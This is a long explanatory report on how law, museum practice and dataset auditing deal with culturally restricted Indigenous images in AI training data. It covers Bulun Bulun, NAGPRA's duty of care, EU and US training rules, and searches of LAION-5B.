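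Copyright is harder to enforce when a developer scrapes images and trains a model overseas. The artists could sue over carpets made abroad because Australian law prohibits importing an article for sale when the importer knows, or ought to know, that making it in Australia would have infringed copyright. A developer who trains overseas may import only the model and none of the pictures. In November 2025 the High Court in London considered a similar British rule in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge accepted that a model could count as an article, but held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. An Australian court need not follow that ruling, and an artist would have a stronger case if the model had memorised a painting.

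### An artist's duty to the clan: Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles

Four years after the carpets case, which protected artists, Justice von Doussa had to decide whether a clan had rights of its own. In 1978 John Bulun Bulun, from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, painted a waterhole sacred to his people, the Ganalbingu, with permission from their senior members. R & T Textiles later imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied much of the painting, and sold more than half of it. When Bulun Bulun sued, the company admitted infringement and consented to permanent injunctions. The most senior Ganalbingu man continued with a separate claim that the clan owned the copyright in equity, the body of law that courts developed to supplement strict legal rights.

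Evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment shows that Ganalbingu permission depends closely on how the painting is used. Bulun Bulun could probably license it to an art book without consulting the other traditional owners, but all of them had to agree to its mass production on fabric. Training a commercial image generator seems much closer to mass production than to publication in an art book.

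The clan lost its ownership claim because, under the Copyright Act, the author of an artistic work owns the copyright. A group can share it only if its members jointly made the work, and supplying the idea or the ritual knowledge is not enough. The judge also declined to treat Ganalbingu law as binding on outsiders, but he admitted it as evidence of the relationship between the artist and his people. On that basis he found that Bulun Bulun owed them a fiduciary duty, an obligation of loyalty like the one a company director owes the company. The artist could sell his painting and keep the money, but he could not exploit it in ways contrary to Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against infringers. Because he had already taken such steps, the judge dismissed the clan's claim.

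The judge added that if a copyright owner fails or refuses to act against misuse of ritual knowledge, the clan may go to court itself. In an extreme case, a judge could declare that the owner holds the copyright on trust for the clan. This is the most useful part of the decision for communities, but it is less secure than the rest because the judge did not need it to decide the case. The textile company also took no part in the trial, so a federal minister who had intervened was left to argue the other side.

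A scraper owes the clan no fiduciary duty, because that duty comes from the trust the clan placed in the artist. Under *Bulun Bulun*, however, the clan has a way to enforce the artist's copyright when the artist will not, or when nobody can find the owner. This could help a clan that searches datasets itself, since few artists know which ones contain their work. The clan would still face the problem of copying done overseas, and it would get nothing once the copyright had expired.

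A photographer whom elders admitted to a ceremony on strict terms might owe them a similar duty. Recognising that duty would extend the decision, and the argument for doing so is stronger if the pictures stayed private. Bulun Bulun had sold his painting and allowed a book to reproduce it, so the judge concluded that its imagery could not be so secret that he must have meant to hold it for the clan.

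### Laws that recognise collective rights

A statute can make the community itself the owner, which the judge in *Bulun Bulun* could not do. Kenya did this in 2016 with the Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act, which protects designs, body painting, dress and other expressions without requiring an individual author. Protection does not depend on registration and has no fixed end date, and outsiders need the community's prior informed consent to exploit what the Act covers. Mexico's federal heritage law of January 2022, as enacted, likewise declares that the heritage of Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples belongs to them collectively. It requires free, prior and informed consent for outside use and sets fines and prison terms for violations.

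As written, these laws suit culturally restricted images far better than copyright does, but enforcement is their weakness. Kenya's Act was eight years old when the country's State Department of Culture ran the campaign that Kasosi criticised, which used AI-generated pictures of Maasai ornaments. A community suing a developer who scrapes from servers in another country and has no office in Nairobi or Mexico City would first have to persuade a court that the national law applies, and then collect on the judgment abroad.

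A model law that Pacific countries drafted in 2002 comes closest to addressing scraping. According to McIntyre and O'Dell, it would require the traditional owners' prior and informed consent for acts that include reproducing cultural expressions and making them available online. The model law is not binding until a parliament adopts it. In the United States, NAGPRA gives tribes claims to human remains and cultural items in museums but no general control over photographs of them.

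An international treaty could help with the cross-border problem by committing many countries to similar rules. WIPO set up a committee in 2000 to negotiate on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions, which include designs, dances and ceremonies. The committee's only result so far is the treaty of May 2024, which Australia has signed, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026). The treaty covers patents that draw on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, so it doesn't restrict copying a picture of a ceremony.

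The committee has draft articles, but no treaty, on cultural expressions. Countries still disagree about whether the rules should be binding, who should benefit and what should happen to material already in the public domain. One approach in the drafts would place the strongest controls on secret or sacred expressions and much weaker ones on widely known expressions. This would suit restricted images well, provided that leaked images stayed under the strongest controls.

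### Australia's unfinished ICIP law

Australia has not passed a law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP). EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026) reports that ICIP itself is not a legal right there, although copyright, confidence and consumer law incidentally protect parts of it. A community cannot sue a dataset maker simply for breaching its ICIP.

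The federal government has promised a stand-alone law. It consulted communities between March and June 2024 and set aside A$13.4 million over four years for the work. A parliamentary report, *The commercial opportunity of protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, describes a plan to address fake art, merchandise and souvenirs first and broader rights later. CAMD's *OFTA Consultation update* told museums to expect the first bill in 2025. The bill did not arrive, and the Office for the Arts page *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* still describes officials as "exploring legislative options".

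In a 2026 submission, IP Australia, the agency that runs the patent and trade mark systems, supported the proposed law but described it as complex and long-term, and called for an interim strategy. One measure it suggested considering is a database, managed by communities under their own protocols, that outsiders could use to identify Indigenous knowledge and contact its owners. This would help developers ask permission even without a new legal right.

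Starting with fake art would also leave most restricted photographs until the second stage. Existing law deals with false labels. The Australian courts imposed a A$2.3 million penalty on Birubi, a souvenir company, for misleading buyers about the origin of its products. Arts Law, a legal centre for artists, welcomed the judgment but pointed out that selling fake Aboriginal art remains legal if the seller makes no misleading claims about it. Someone who sells a generator's output as genuine Aboriginal art would risk a similar penalty, but someone who scrapes a photograph of a ceremony and says nothing about it would not.

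### Rules on AI training

Governments have been writing rules for AI training with authors, publishers and record companies in mind. The European Union's are the most detailed. Its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for mining in scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for mining for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable.

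In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany applied the research exception to LAION, the maker of LAION-5B. The photographer Robert Kneschke had objected that LAION downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption, although the website's terms forbade automated downloading. The court held that building a free dataset for researchers counted as scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

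The opt-out under Article 4 is of little use to a source community because only the copyright owner can exercise it. If a museum or a photographer's heirs own the copyright in a picture, the community has to persuade them to opt out. If the copyright has expired, nobody can opt out. A website operator can still use technical signals to ask crawlers to stay away, but the directive provides no copyright claim over such a picture if a crawler ignores them.

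Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who release new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the summary, which follows an official template, developers list their main datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily. A community could learn from this that a developer had scraped a particular museum's site, but usually not which pictures it took. Regulators enforce these duties, and the Act doesn't give communities a right to have images removed.

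American law has no opt-out of this kind. Courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. Judge William Alsup, in the case against Anthropic, did not extend that ruling to keeping a library of pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence presented, but warned that such training would often be illegal because a model's output could flood the market for the originals.

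Ross Intelligence copied legal summaries to build a rival search tool and lost in the trial court in February 2025. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026, but distinguished its tool from generative AI. None of these cases involved photographs of ceremonies, and the fair use test suits such photographs poorly. A community that would never sell a picture of its ritual has no sales to lose, so the harm it cares about barely counts under the market factor. Fair use also becomes an issue only if the community owns a copyright that is still in force.

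Australia has taken a firmer line than either. Burton's *First Nations intellectual property vs AI* reports that Arts Law warned that a proposed data mining exception "gravely undermines" First Nations cultural and intellectual property. In October 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled the exception out. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an industry group, quotes her in a letter as saying that this gave creators certainty, but complains that the government has since begun to consider compulsory and collective licensing. In November 2026, a parliamentary inquiry backed finding a new way to pay artists, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).

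For now, a developer who copies an in-copyright painting in Australia to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a major plaintiff firm is exploring a class action over such training. The October 2025 decision created no new right, so Mountford's photographs remain free of copyright. Compulsory licensing could even reduce communities' control, because it would pay owners without letting them refuse.

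### What a community can enforce

The table sets out the main legal routes as they stood in December 2026.

| Legal route | Where | Against whom | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in a recent artwork | Most countries | Anyone who copies it without a licence or an exception | The artist or heirs must usually sue; no protection for style or inherited designs; the EU and US allow some training |
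| A clan's claim through the artist's copyright | Australia | The artist, and an infringer if the copyright owner does not act | Rests on remarks in *Bulun Bulun*; ends when the copyright does |
| Breach of confidence | Australia, with similar law in other common-law countries | Whoever received the secret, and later holders who have notice | The image must still be relatively secret |
| Consumer law on misleading claims | Australia | Sellers who pass off products as Aboriginal-made | Does not cover scraping or honestly labelled imitations |
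| Collective-rights statutes | Kenya; Mexico under its 2022 law | People who exploit protected heritage without consent | Hard to enforce against developers abroad |
| Opt-out from text and data mining | EU | Dataset makers and developers outside the research exception | Only the copyright owner can use it |
| AI Act transparency duties | EU | Developers of general-purpose models | Regulators enforce them; summaries rarely identify single images |
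| ICIP as a right in itself | Not yet available in Australia | Nobody | The government is still exploring options for a law |

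## How museums handle restricted images and their return

The Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA) of 1990 requires American museums to return certain Native American holdings. The law covers human remains and objects, but not pictures of them. Since January 2024, museums have also needed consent before they show or study those holdings, and some have extended the idea to photographs. Museums therefore have more practice than dataset makers at withholding images for a community's sake.

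### Consent before access

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (2023) set out the 2024 requirement known as the duty of care. A museum must consult lineal descendants, tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations about how it stores and handles human remains and cultural items, and must make a reasonable effort to accommodate their traditional knowledge. It must also obtain free, prior and informed consent before allowing any exhibition of, access to or research on this material.

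The rule applies to any institution or state or local agency that holds such material and receives federal funds. It covers a private university's museum if the university gets a federal grant for any purpose. "Cultural items" are funerary objects, sacred objects that religious leaders need for present-day ceremonies, and objects of cultural patrimony, which are so central to a group that no individual could sell or give them away.

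Research here includes any study, analysis or examination, and any "other means of acquiring or preserving information". It can even include moving a collection into new boxes. The National NAGPRA Program's *Guidance on the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA)* (2024) explains that a museum may list its holdings from old catalogue cards without asking anyone, but needs consent before a bone specialist examines remains to count the individuals.

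If the tribes that a museum contacts do not reply, or if it cannot work out which tribes to contact, it still may not exhibit the material, study it or let anyone else see it. Under the European Union's opt-out rule for data mining, by contrast, silence counts as permission.

The consent requirement was stronger than what regulators had first proposed. According to the Department of the Interior's *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act Systematic Processes* (2023), the earlier draft would only have required museums to limit access and research. Many commenters, including tribes, wanted more, while five objected that the duty of care went beyond what Congress had authorised. The department decided to require consent but declined to ban research and exhibition outright, saying that a ban would exceed its authority. It declined to cover all Native American collections for a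 similar reason.

Some museums responded to the NAGPRA rule by closing exhibits and halting research. Haas, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *NAGPRA in Archaeological Practice*, call these responses heavy-handed and suggest that the museums may not have worked enough with tribes beforehand to identify sensitive material. The authors, who work for museums, universities and two tribes, welcome the rule despite the extra work it has brought the tribes. Closing a gallery protects the objects in it, but the museum still has to find out which ones the tribes want to restrict.

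### How far the rule reaches images

The regulations define human remains as a physical part of a body, so a photograph does not count as remains. A photograph of a sacred object is not normally a sacred object either. Using an old photograph does not fall under the rule, but taking a new one plausibly does, because the photographer needs access to the object and the photograph preserves information about it. The table applies this reading to some common situations.

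| Situation | Does the duty of care require consent? |
|---|---|
| A covered museum photographs or scans a sacred object in its store | Almost certainly |
| The museum licenses a photograph of the object that it took in 1950 | Not on the wording of the rule |
| A developer trains a model on the 1950 photograph | No: the developer is not a museum and does not handle the object |
| A private collector photographs a sacred object at home | No: the rule covers institutions and agencies |
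| The Smithsonian Institution photographs a sacred object | No: the regulations exclude the Smithsonian |

The University of Michigan's *NAGPRA Policies and Procedures* (2026) sets different rules for new and existing images. Staff may photograph material that is or may be covered by NAGPRA only if the tribes involved request or agree to the pictures. When a tribe requests pictures on a storage device, the university hands over the device and keeps copies only if the tribe consents. The university says that, as a public institution, it "cannot legally prohibit access" to existing images if a request meets the usual legal and professional standards, but it promises a careful review and whatever limits the law permits.

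Michigan tightly controls new images because pictures can become objects of research themselves and circulate further than record keepers intended. Since 1995, federal officials have similarly advised museums to avoid collecting or writing down sensitive information.

Two other universities go further. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *Creation and Publication of images of human remains and cultural objects* (2025) requires written approval from the affiliated tribes before anyone creates or publishes an image of this material. Its definition of an image covers scans, drawings, 3D prints and "any other depictions", which might well include a picture from an image generator. Haas and colleagues explain that the university first adopted the policy in 2020, partly because researchers with past ties to the university kept publishing such pictures after tribes or others had asked them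 to stop. But the penalties are disciplinary, so they are unlikely to deter researchers who have left.

The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation (NAGPRA) Policy* bans new images without permission from descendants, tribes or Native Hawaiian organisations. The campus also removes existing pictures from the public versions of its old archaeological reports until it finishes its inventory or summary of the material. A free-speech lawyer told the student news site *The College Fix* that the ban could apply to someone who photographs an object on public display. A university spokesman replied in the site's article, *U. Tennessee restriction on Native American images prompts legal concerns*, that the policy does not restrict the use of images in classrooms.

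The Fowler Museum at the University of California, Los Angeles, has treated photographs themselves as cultural items. The National Park Service's *Notice of Intended Repatriation* (2026), published in January, lists 766 lots that the museum intends to return as objects of cultural patrimony connected with the Yuhaaviatam of San Manuel Nation, a tribe in southern California. Nearly all are stone, but one lot consists of photographic negatives of petroglyphs (rock carvings). Nobody knows how the museum got the negatives, though they may have arrived in 1986.

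An object counts as cultural patrimony only if the group already considered it inalienable when it lost possession of it. The carvings fit that definition better than film exposed by an unknown photographer, and the notice gives no separate reasoning for the negatives. The museum made the decision itself, and the National Park Service disclaims responsibility for it. The decision is therefore evidence that a museum can choose to return photographs this way, but it doesn't oblige other museums to do the same. Returning the negatives gives the tribe control over any new prints made from them, but not over prints or scans that other people already have.

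### Tiers of access at the Peabody Museum

Harvard's Peabody Museum of Archaeology and Ethnology owns a bear claw necklace that Lewis and Clark collected on their expedition in the early 1800s. Many books and exhibitions have included pictures of it. In 2024 the museum stopped approving requests to publish the pictures until it had consulted under the new regulations, according to its *Collections Access Considerations*. The wording of the duty of care did not clearly require this, since the photographs already existed. The decision stops new authorised uses, but a crawler can still find scans of old books that contain the pictures.

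A staff committee at the Peabody reviews general categories of images, and the museum consults the communities that the objects came from. Some restrictions result from the staff review and others from a community's request. The public can see only part of the collection online. Researchers can apply for an account to view approved sensitive images. Reproducing an image requires separate permission, and anyone who wants to do so must describe how they have worked with the community concerned.

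The Peabody also restricts some pictures because of what people use them to illustrate. In 1961 Michael Rockefeller, a son of the politician Nelson Rockefeller, disappeared in the Asmat region of New Guinea. Editors often ask the museum for a photograph of him with Hubula people, taken earlier that year more than a hundred miles away. Publishing it with a story about the disappearance implies that the Hubula were involved, so the museum offers a portrait of Rockefeller alone instead. An image-text dataset can repeat this false association if it pairs the group photograph with a caption about his disappearance, and a model trained on enough such pairs might learn it.

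The Peabody Museum relied less on case-by-case judgment for objects. Its *Duty of Care for NAGPRA Collections* (2025) records that by April 2025 the museum had taken all funerary belongings, and any objects likely to be funerary, off display before consulting tribes about them.

### The free-speech challenge

When a museum declines to license a picture, it limits what it supplies to others. But a public college in the United States raises a constitutional question if it forbids its teachers to show a picture, because the ban limits what they can say.

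The Los Rios Community College District, which runs four public colleges in the Sacramento area, imposed such a ban in October 2023, before the duty of care existed. It barred teachers and students from making or using pictures and replicas of Native American remains and cultural items, even in students' papers, according to *Los Rios Community College District* by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. The district explains in its *Moratorium on the Use of Human Remains, Native American Cultural Items* that its tribal partners had asked it to stop using remains and cultural items until it either knew they were obtained ethically or had a formal policy. It also wanted to honour tribal beliefs and build trust while it negotiated returns.

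FIRE (2025) argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. A ban on pictures of one subject restricts speech based on its content, and a public body can normally defend such a rule only by showing that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. FIRE contends that showing respect for a group is not a compelling interest, even when the group has asked for the rule. The district had replied that it had a strong public interest in the dignity of the dead and that the burden on teaching was slight. FIRE answered that the district had recalled thousands of images and reproductions.

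FIRE is an advocacy group, and many of the cases it cites have little to do with museum photographs, such as those about protests at soldiers' funerals. The closest is a 1997 appeals court decision against a state university that had removed photographs of history professors posing with antique weapons. That court's rulings do not bind courts in California, and FIRE has made its case against Los Rios by letter, so no judge has considered the tribes' interests in this dispute. Still, the objection is strong where the ban stops a student from using a photograph from a published book, because the district did not own the picture and using it would not have affected the tribe's claim to the object.

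The district has since moved towards FIRE's position. The ARC Academic Senate's *Academic Senate Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026), from one of the four colleges, describe a draft policy that affirms teachers' right to use images, photographs and replicas as the law allows. Someone at the meeting objected that the law may not be enough, because the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to control cultural heritage. They suggested wording that urged consultation with tribes. The district invited 37 tribes to comment on the policy, and eight did. It expected to finish the policy and end the moratorium by the end of 2026, according to the Los Rios Community College District's *NAGPRA and CalNAGPRA*.

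California State University, a separate, much larger system, considered a similar ban. Heterodox Academy, an association that campaigns for open inquiry, reported that a draft policy of May 2025 effectively barred images and replicas from teaching and research. The final version of November 2025 dropped the ban. A spokesman quoted in The College Fix's *Some California colleges still ban showing Native American cultural items in class* said the policy instead recommends, as best practice, written consent from all affiliated or potentially affiliated tribes before using, reproducing or distributing such images. The California Health and Safety Code does require the university to prohibit teaching or research with the actual remains and cultural items in its possession.

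The First Amendment gives private AI companies no reason to include restricted images, because it limits only the government. A state university that leaves such images out of its own dataset is making an ordinary choice about what to publish. Its legal position would be weaker if it forbade its professors to compile datasets from published photographs.

### The Harvard daguerreotypes

Another dispute at the Peabody concerned photographs that NAGPRA did not cover. In 1850 the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz commissioned pictures of enslaved people in South Carolina to support his theory that the human races had separate origins. The photographer, Joseph Zealy, made daguerreotypes, early photographs on silvered metal plates. Fifteen survive, showing seven people, including a man named Renty and his daughter Delia. They were not free to refuse, and they had to undress for the camera. Museum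 staff found the plates in 1976.

Tamara Lanier, who says she is descended from Renty, sued Harvard in 2019 for the plates and for damages. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected her claim to own them, because being the subject of a photograph gives a person no ownership of it for descendants to inherit. But the court let her sue over the emotional distress that Harvard had allegedly caused by how it treated her when she came forward. The two sides settled in May 2025. Harvard agreed to give up the plates, which were to go to the International African American Museum in Charleston, South Carolina, rather than to Lanier. The financial terms are confidential, and Harvard has not accepted that she is Renty's descendant.

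The objection to these photographs was based on how and why they were taken. No religious rule forbade anyone to see them, and no tribal government spoke for the people in them. The coercion is unusually well documented, with records of who ordered the pictures, who took them and why. A dataset maker who looked up this history would find the problem, but one who checked only for sacred objects or labels added by a community would miss it.

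The settlement also shows that returning an image does little to control copies of it. A daguerreotype has no negative, so whoever holds the plate has the original, but books, newspapers and websites have reproduced these pictures for decades. The pictures are too old to be under copyright, so the new owner cannot use copyright law to stop a developer from training on a reproduction.

### Open access and its exceptions

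While some museums were withdrawing pictures, others were releasing them in bulk. The Metropolitan Museum of Art made about 375,000 images free for any use in 2017, and the Smithsonian followed in 2020 with 2.8 million. Both used Creative Commons Zero, a legal tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows. Users can copy, alter and sell the pictures without asking permission.

These programmes are very useful to teachers, artists, scholars and makers of datasets. Both museums also publish machine-readable catalogue data, so a developer can collect thousands of pictures with accurate descriptions. Crawlers, which now strain many museum websites, can gather the rest. The weakness of these releases is that museums consider copyright first. Staff can check fairly quickly whether an old photograph is in the public domain, but finding out whether a community restricts it takes research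 and consultation.

A museum that releases a restricted image under Creative Commons Zero will find the mistake hard to correct, because the permission is irrevocable. It can delete the image from its own site but cannot withdraw permission from people who already have a copy. The Smithsonian kept some culturally sensitive material out of its Creative Commons Zero release, while it could still control every copy.

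The Smithsonian's National Anthropological Archives, which holds hundreds of thousands of photographs, used to limit access mainly because of copyright and donors' conditions. It now also restricts material because it is culturally sensitive. NAGPRA's regulations do not require this, because the Smithsonian returns remains and objects under a separate 1989 law.

Archivists have a professional standard for such decisions, the *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials*. A group called the First Archivist Circle issued the protocols in 2007, asking archives to consult tribes and limit access to sensitive records, including photographs. The Society of American Archivists did not endorse them until 2018. In *Indigenous Media Portal*, Minks, Ridge and colleagues (2026) say the endorsement had a major effect, and that the Smithsonian and the Library of Congress encouraged other archives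 by applying the protocols to some collections.

Minks and colleagues tried to apply the protocols at the University of Oklahoma. They and eight tribal partners built a pilot website of historic photographs, oral histories and radio broadcasts. They found that good catalogue records were very important because a library can reuse them on other platforms. They also describe how hard it is to follow the protocols at the scale of a large institution. Their project involved eight partners, while a web-scale dataset is likely to contain the pictures of hundreds of peoples.

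### What carries over to datasets

The duty of care's default would be the simplest museum practice for dataset makers to adopt. They would leave out images of human remains, burial goods and ceremonial objects until someone with authority agrees to their use. This loses little, because they can add an image once a community consents. The default should be limited to certain kinds of material, because excluding every picture of Native American people would also remove portraits, sports photographs and artworks that their makers are happy to share, and would make models worse at depicting those communities. The federal rule avoids this by covering defined classes of material, although a museum with a catalogue can apply such classes more easily than a program sorting unlabelled pictures can.

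Tiered access also works for datasets, provided that one organisation holds the files. It could offer most images for download and let approved researchers view the sensitive ones on its own machines, much as the Peabody does with its accounts. This does not work for a dataset of links, because the original websites control access to the images. If an approved researcher trains an image generator on the restricted tier and releases it, the public may be able to generate likenesses of pictures that it could not have viewed directly. The conditions of access would therefore have to cover training and the release of models as well as viewing and publication.

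Provenance research is too slow to apply to billions of images one at a time, and museums don't always research items individually either. The Fowler Museum grouped its holdings by accession, meaning a batch of items that arrived together, and found that one batch consisted of the petroglyph negatives. A dataset maker could likewise investigate a photographer, an expedition or a museum's web collection and then make one decision about hundreds of pictures. This would find the Zealy daguerreotypes wherever the caption or web page named them, but not an anonymous copy on a social media site.

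Other museum practices depend on controlling the only copy, or nearly the only one. Covering a display case works because visitors have to come to the case. Refusing to license images of the bear claw necklace does not affect pictures already in print, and handing over a negative does not retrieve prints already made from it. Michigan lets a tribe change or revoke its instructions at any time, but warns that the university may be unable to undo what it did under earlier instructions. A dataset maker could make the same promise about future versions, but could not recall versions others have downloaded or models they have trained.

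## Checking whether a dataset contains restricted images

Dataset makers have to find restricted images before they can leave them out, but large datasets have too many images for anyone to look at them all. LAION-5B links to 5.85 billion images. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated that a person working normal weeks would need 781 years to look at each one for a second. Auditors therefore search for images they suspect are there, or inspect a small sample and estimate what the rest contains. Either way, it helps to know how restricted images get into a dataset.

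### Routes into a dataset

Some dataset makers collect from museums directly. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) describe how their company, Spawning, built a training set of 12.4 million images. They selected these from 23.1 million pictures gathered from galleries, libraries, archives, museums and sites that pool such collections, and 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia. They took only pictures marked as free of copyright, which doesn't account for a community's rules. On Wikimedia they also dropped pictures that users had tagged with restrictions other than copyright, but this removes a picture of a sacred object only if a volunteer has tagged it.

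Restricted images can also enter a dataset through scanned books, including photographs that a museum has since withdrawn. Meyer and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their downloads were scanned documents, and a model tagged 8.7 million of them. The researchers were looking for pages containing only text, so a book plate of a ceremony would probably have counted as an ordinary picture.

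Tourists' photographs enter datasets through blogs and photo-sharing sites, and professionals' photographs through stock libraries. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a search tool that covers about 12 million of the images used to train that image generator and gives a count for each website. About 497,000 of them came from the stock library 123RF, 146,000 from Blogspot and 121,000 from Flickr.

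Family and school photographs come from personal blogs, video sites and school web pages. Human Rights Watch has documented this route in LAION-5B.

### What museum traffic shows

A museum can often tell that bots are collecting its pages. In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which promotes open access to cultural collections, sent a survey to email lists for people who run such collections online. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, reports that 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied. Of these, 39 had seen their traffic rise, and 27 of the 39 blamed bots that gather AI training data. Another seven thought bots might be contributing.

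Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the trouble is. Respondents also answered a question about "bot traffic" in general, so the link to AI rests on their own judgement, and Weinberg calls tracing the source of traffic "more art than science". The survey measured visits to websites, so it does not show which images the bots downloaded, whether any community restricts those images, or whether the images ended up in a dataset.

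One respondent reported that bots discovered a semi-private archive that normally had a handful of visitors a day and immediately overwhelmed it with traffic. Weinberg also found no sign that bots behave differently when a collection carries legal restrictions. An archive that has relied on obscurity to protect sensitive pictures can no longer count on it. Bots have continued to put pressure on museums, according to the Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026), which covers a new white paper on what the bots cost cultural institutions.

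### Human Rights Watch's study of LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch's *Australia*, published in July 2024, reported that LAION-5B contained links to 190 photographs of children from every Australian state and territory. Some captions or web addresses included the children's names, and one included the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Families had posted some of the pictures, and schools or photographers hired by the families had posted others. One came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in searches.

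The captions identified some of the children as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. Human Rights Watch warned that removing a picture from the dataset does not undo what AI models have already learned from it, and that this could harm Indigenous Australians in particular because of mourning restrictions. The warning concerns what may happen when someone in a picture dies, and is not a finding about any of the 190 photographs.

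The study found personal photographs but did not establish that any were secret or sacred. One shows three boys wearing traditional body paint, and only their family or community could tell an auditor whether they are happy for anyone to see it. The children's privacy is also a serious concern, but it is separate from whether a community's rule has been broken.

The study also doesn't show how common such photographs are, because the researchers were looking for Australian children rather than sampling at random. Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of the items in the dataset, or fewer than 5,850. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, gives the sample as 5,850 links. If those had been a random sample, the 190 pictures found would imply about 190 million pictures of identifiable Australian children in LAION-5B, more than thirty for every child in the country.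 The search proves that the dataset contains at least 190 such pictures.

LAION confirmed on 1 June 2024 that the dataset contained the photographs, and promised to remove them. It denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim, a claim that searching the dataset cannot test. It told Information Age that a "handpicked" sample could not support serious conclusions, and that everything Human Rights Watch had found was on the public internet. It added that deleting links would leave the original pictures online for others to collect, often for datasets that outsiders could not inspect. It advised parents not to post sensitive pictures.

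LAION was right about the sample and the originals. Its advice to parents fits the evidence less well, because schools and photographers had uploaded some of the pictures, and some had been online for years before LAION-5B existed. Families also can't know in advance whose photograph they will need to withdraw for mourning.

In a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that LAION had still not confirmed the removals by 9 July. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset that August, and Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* confirmed that this version no longer included the reported photographs, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

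### Searching by source and caption

An auditor can begin without opening any pictures, by matching the addresses in the dataset against a list of likely websites, such as those of ethnographic museums and mission archives. However, most datasets record the address of the image file but not of the page on which it appeared. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, an open dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. Of the images from the 50 web domains that supplied the most images with English captions, about 27% were stored on delivery networks, which hold files for many websites, and another 19% on website-hosting services. A museum that keeps its pictures with such a company would not appear under its own name. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish the page address as well.

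Reposting also hides where an image came from. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found 168 images of CVs in a sample of CommonPool and matched each to a real person. The files for 107 of them were hosted at addresses belonging to Bing and Pinterest. A photograph of a ceremony could be reposted in the same way, and checking image addresses against a list of museum websites would miss it.

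Searching captions finds some restricted images that source lists miss. The search has to cover every language the captions may be in, as well as older names and variant spellings. Early photographs of the Hopi may appear under "Moqui", an older name that outsiders used, and katsina dances under "kachina". Many websites write Aṉangu and Māori without the marks, as "Anangu" and "Maori". Searching only in English leaves a large gap, because only 6.3 million of the 12.8 million image-text pairs in CommonPool's smallest release have English captions.

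An auditor looking for the name of a people, a ceremony or a photographer should search the captions, any text visible in the picture, and the data that cameras and editing software embed in the file. Lee and colleagues searched all three for copyright notices and found 123,096 images with at least one. Captions accounted for only 10,585 of these.

A search finds only what somebody wrote down, and a tourist may have captioned a picture with only a date. In Public Domain 12M, a model wrote the captions from the pictures alone, so they will often omit the name of a people even when the museum recorded it. An auditor should search the museum's own descriptions on Spawning's website.

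A keyword search for a people's name may return pornography, so the results need careful handling before anyone from that community sees them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that 34,516 captions in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin. About a third of these image-caption pairs (11,782) also had a word suggesting pornography in the caption or web address, though the word list included ambiguous terms such as "hot". LAION's automatic flag had marked only 164 of the 11,782 as unsafe.

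### Searching by image

If the community or a museum has a copy of a restricted photograph, software can search the dataset for it. A model converts the photograph into a list of numbers, and the software finds the images in the dataset whose numbers are closest. With a strict threshold, the search returns copies of the same picture. Spawning used a strict threshold to find duplicates in its own collection. With a looser threshold, the search also returns pictures that look similar, which may include other views of the same object and many irrelevant images.

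A related method compares the digital fingerprints of images in a dataset with those of known images. According to Gizmodo, researchers at Stanford University used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft fingerprinting tool, to look for child abuse images in LAION-5B in 2023. That audit could draw on lists of known images that police and child-protection groups maintain. No such list exists for restricted images, and many communities would refuse to help compile one because it would put their most sensitive photographs in one place.

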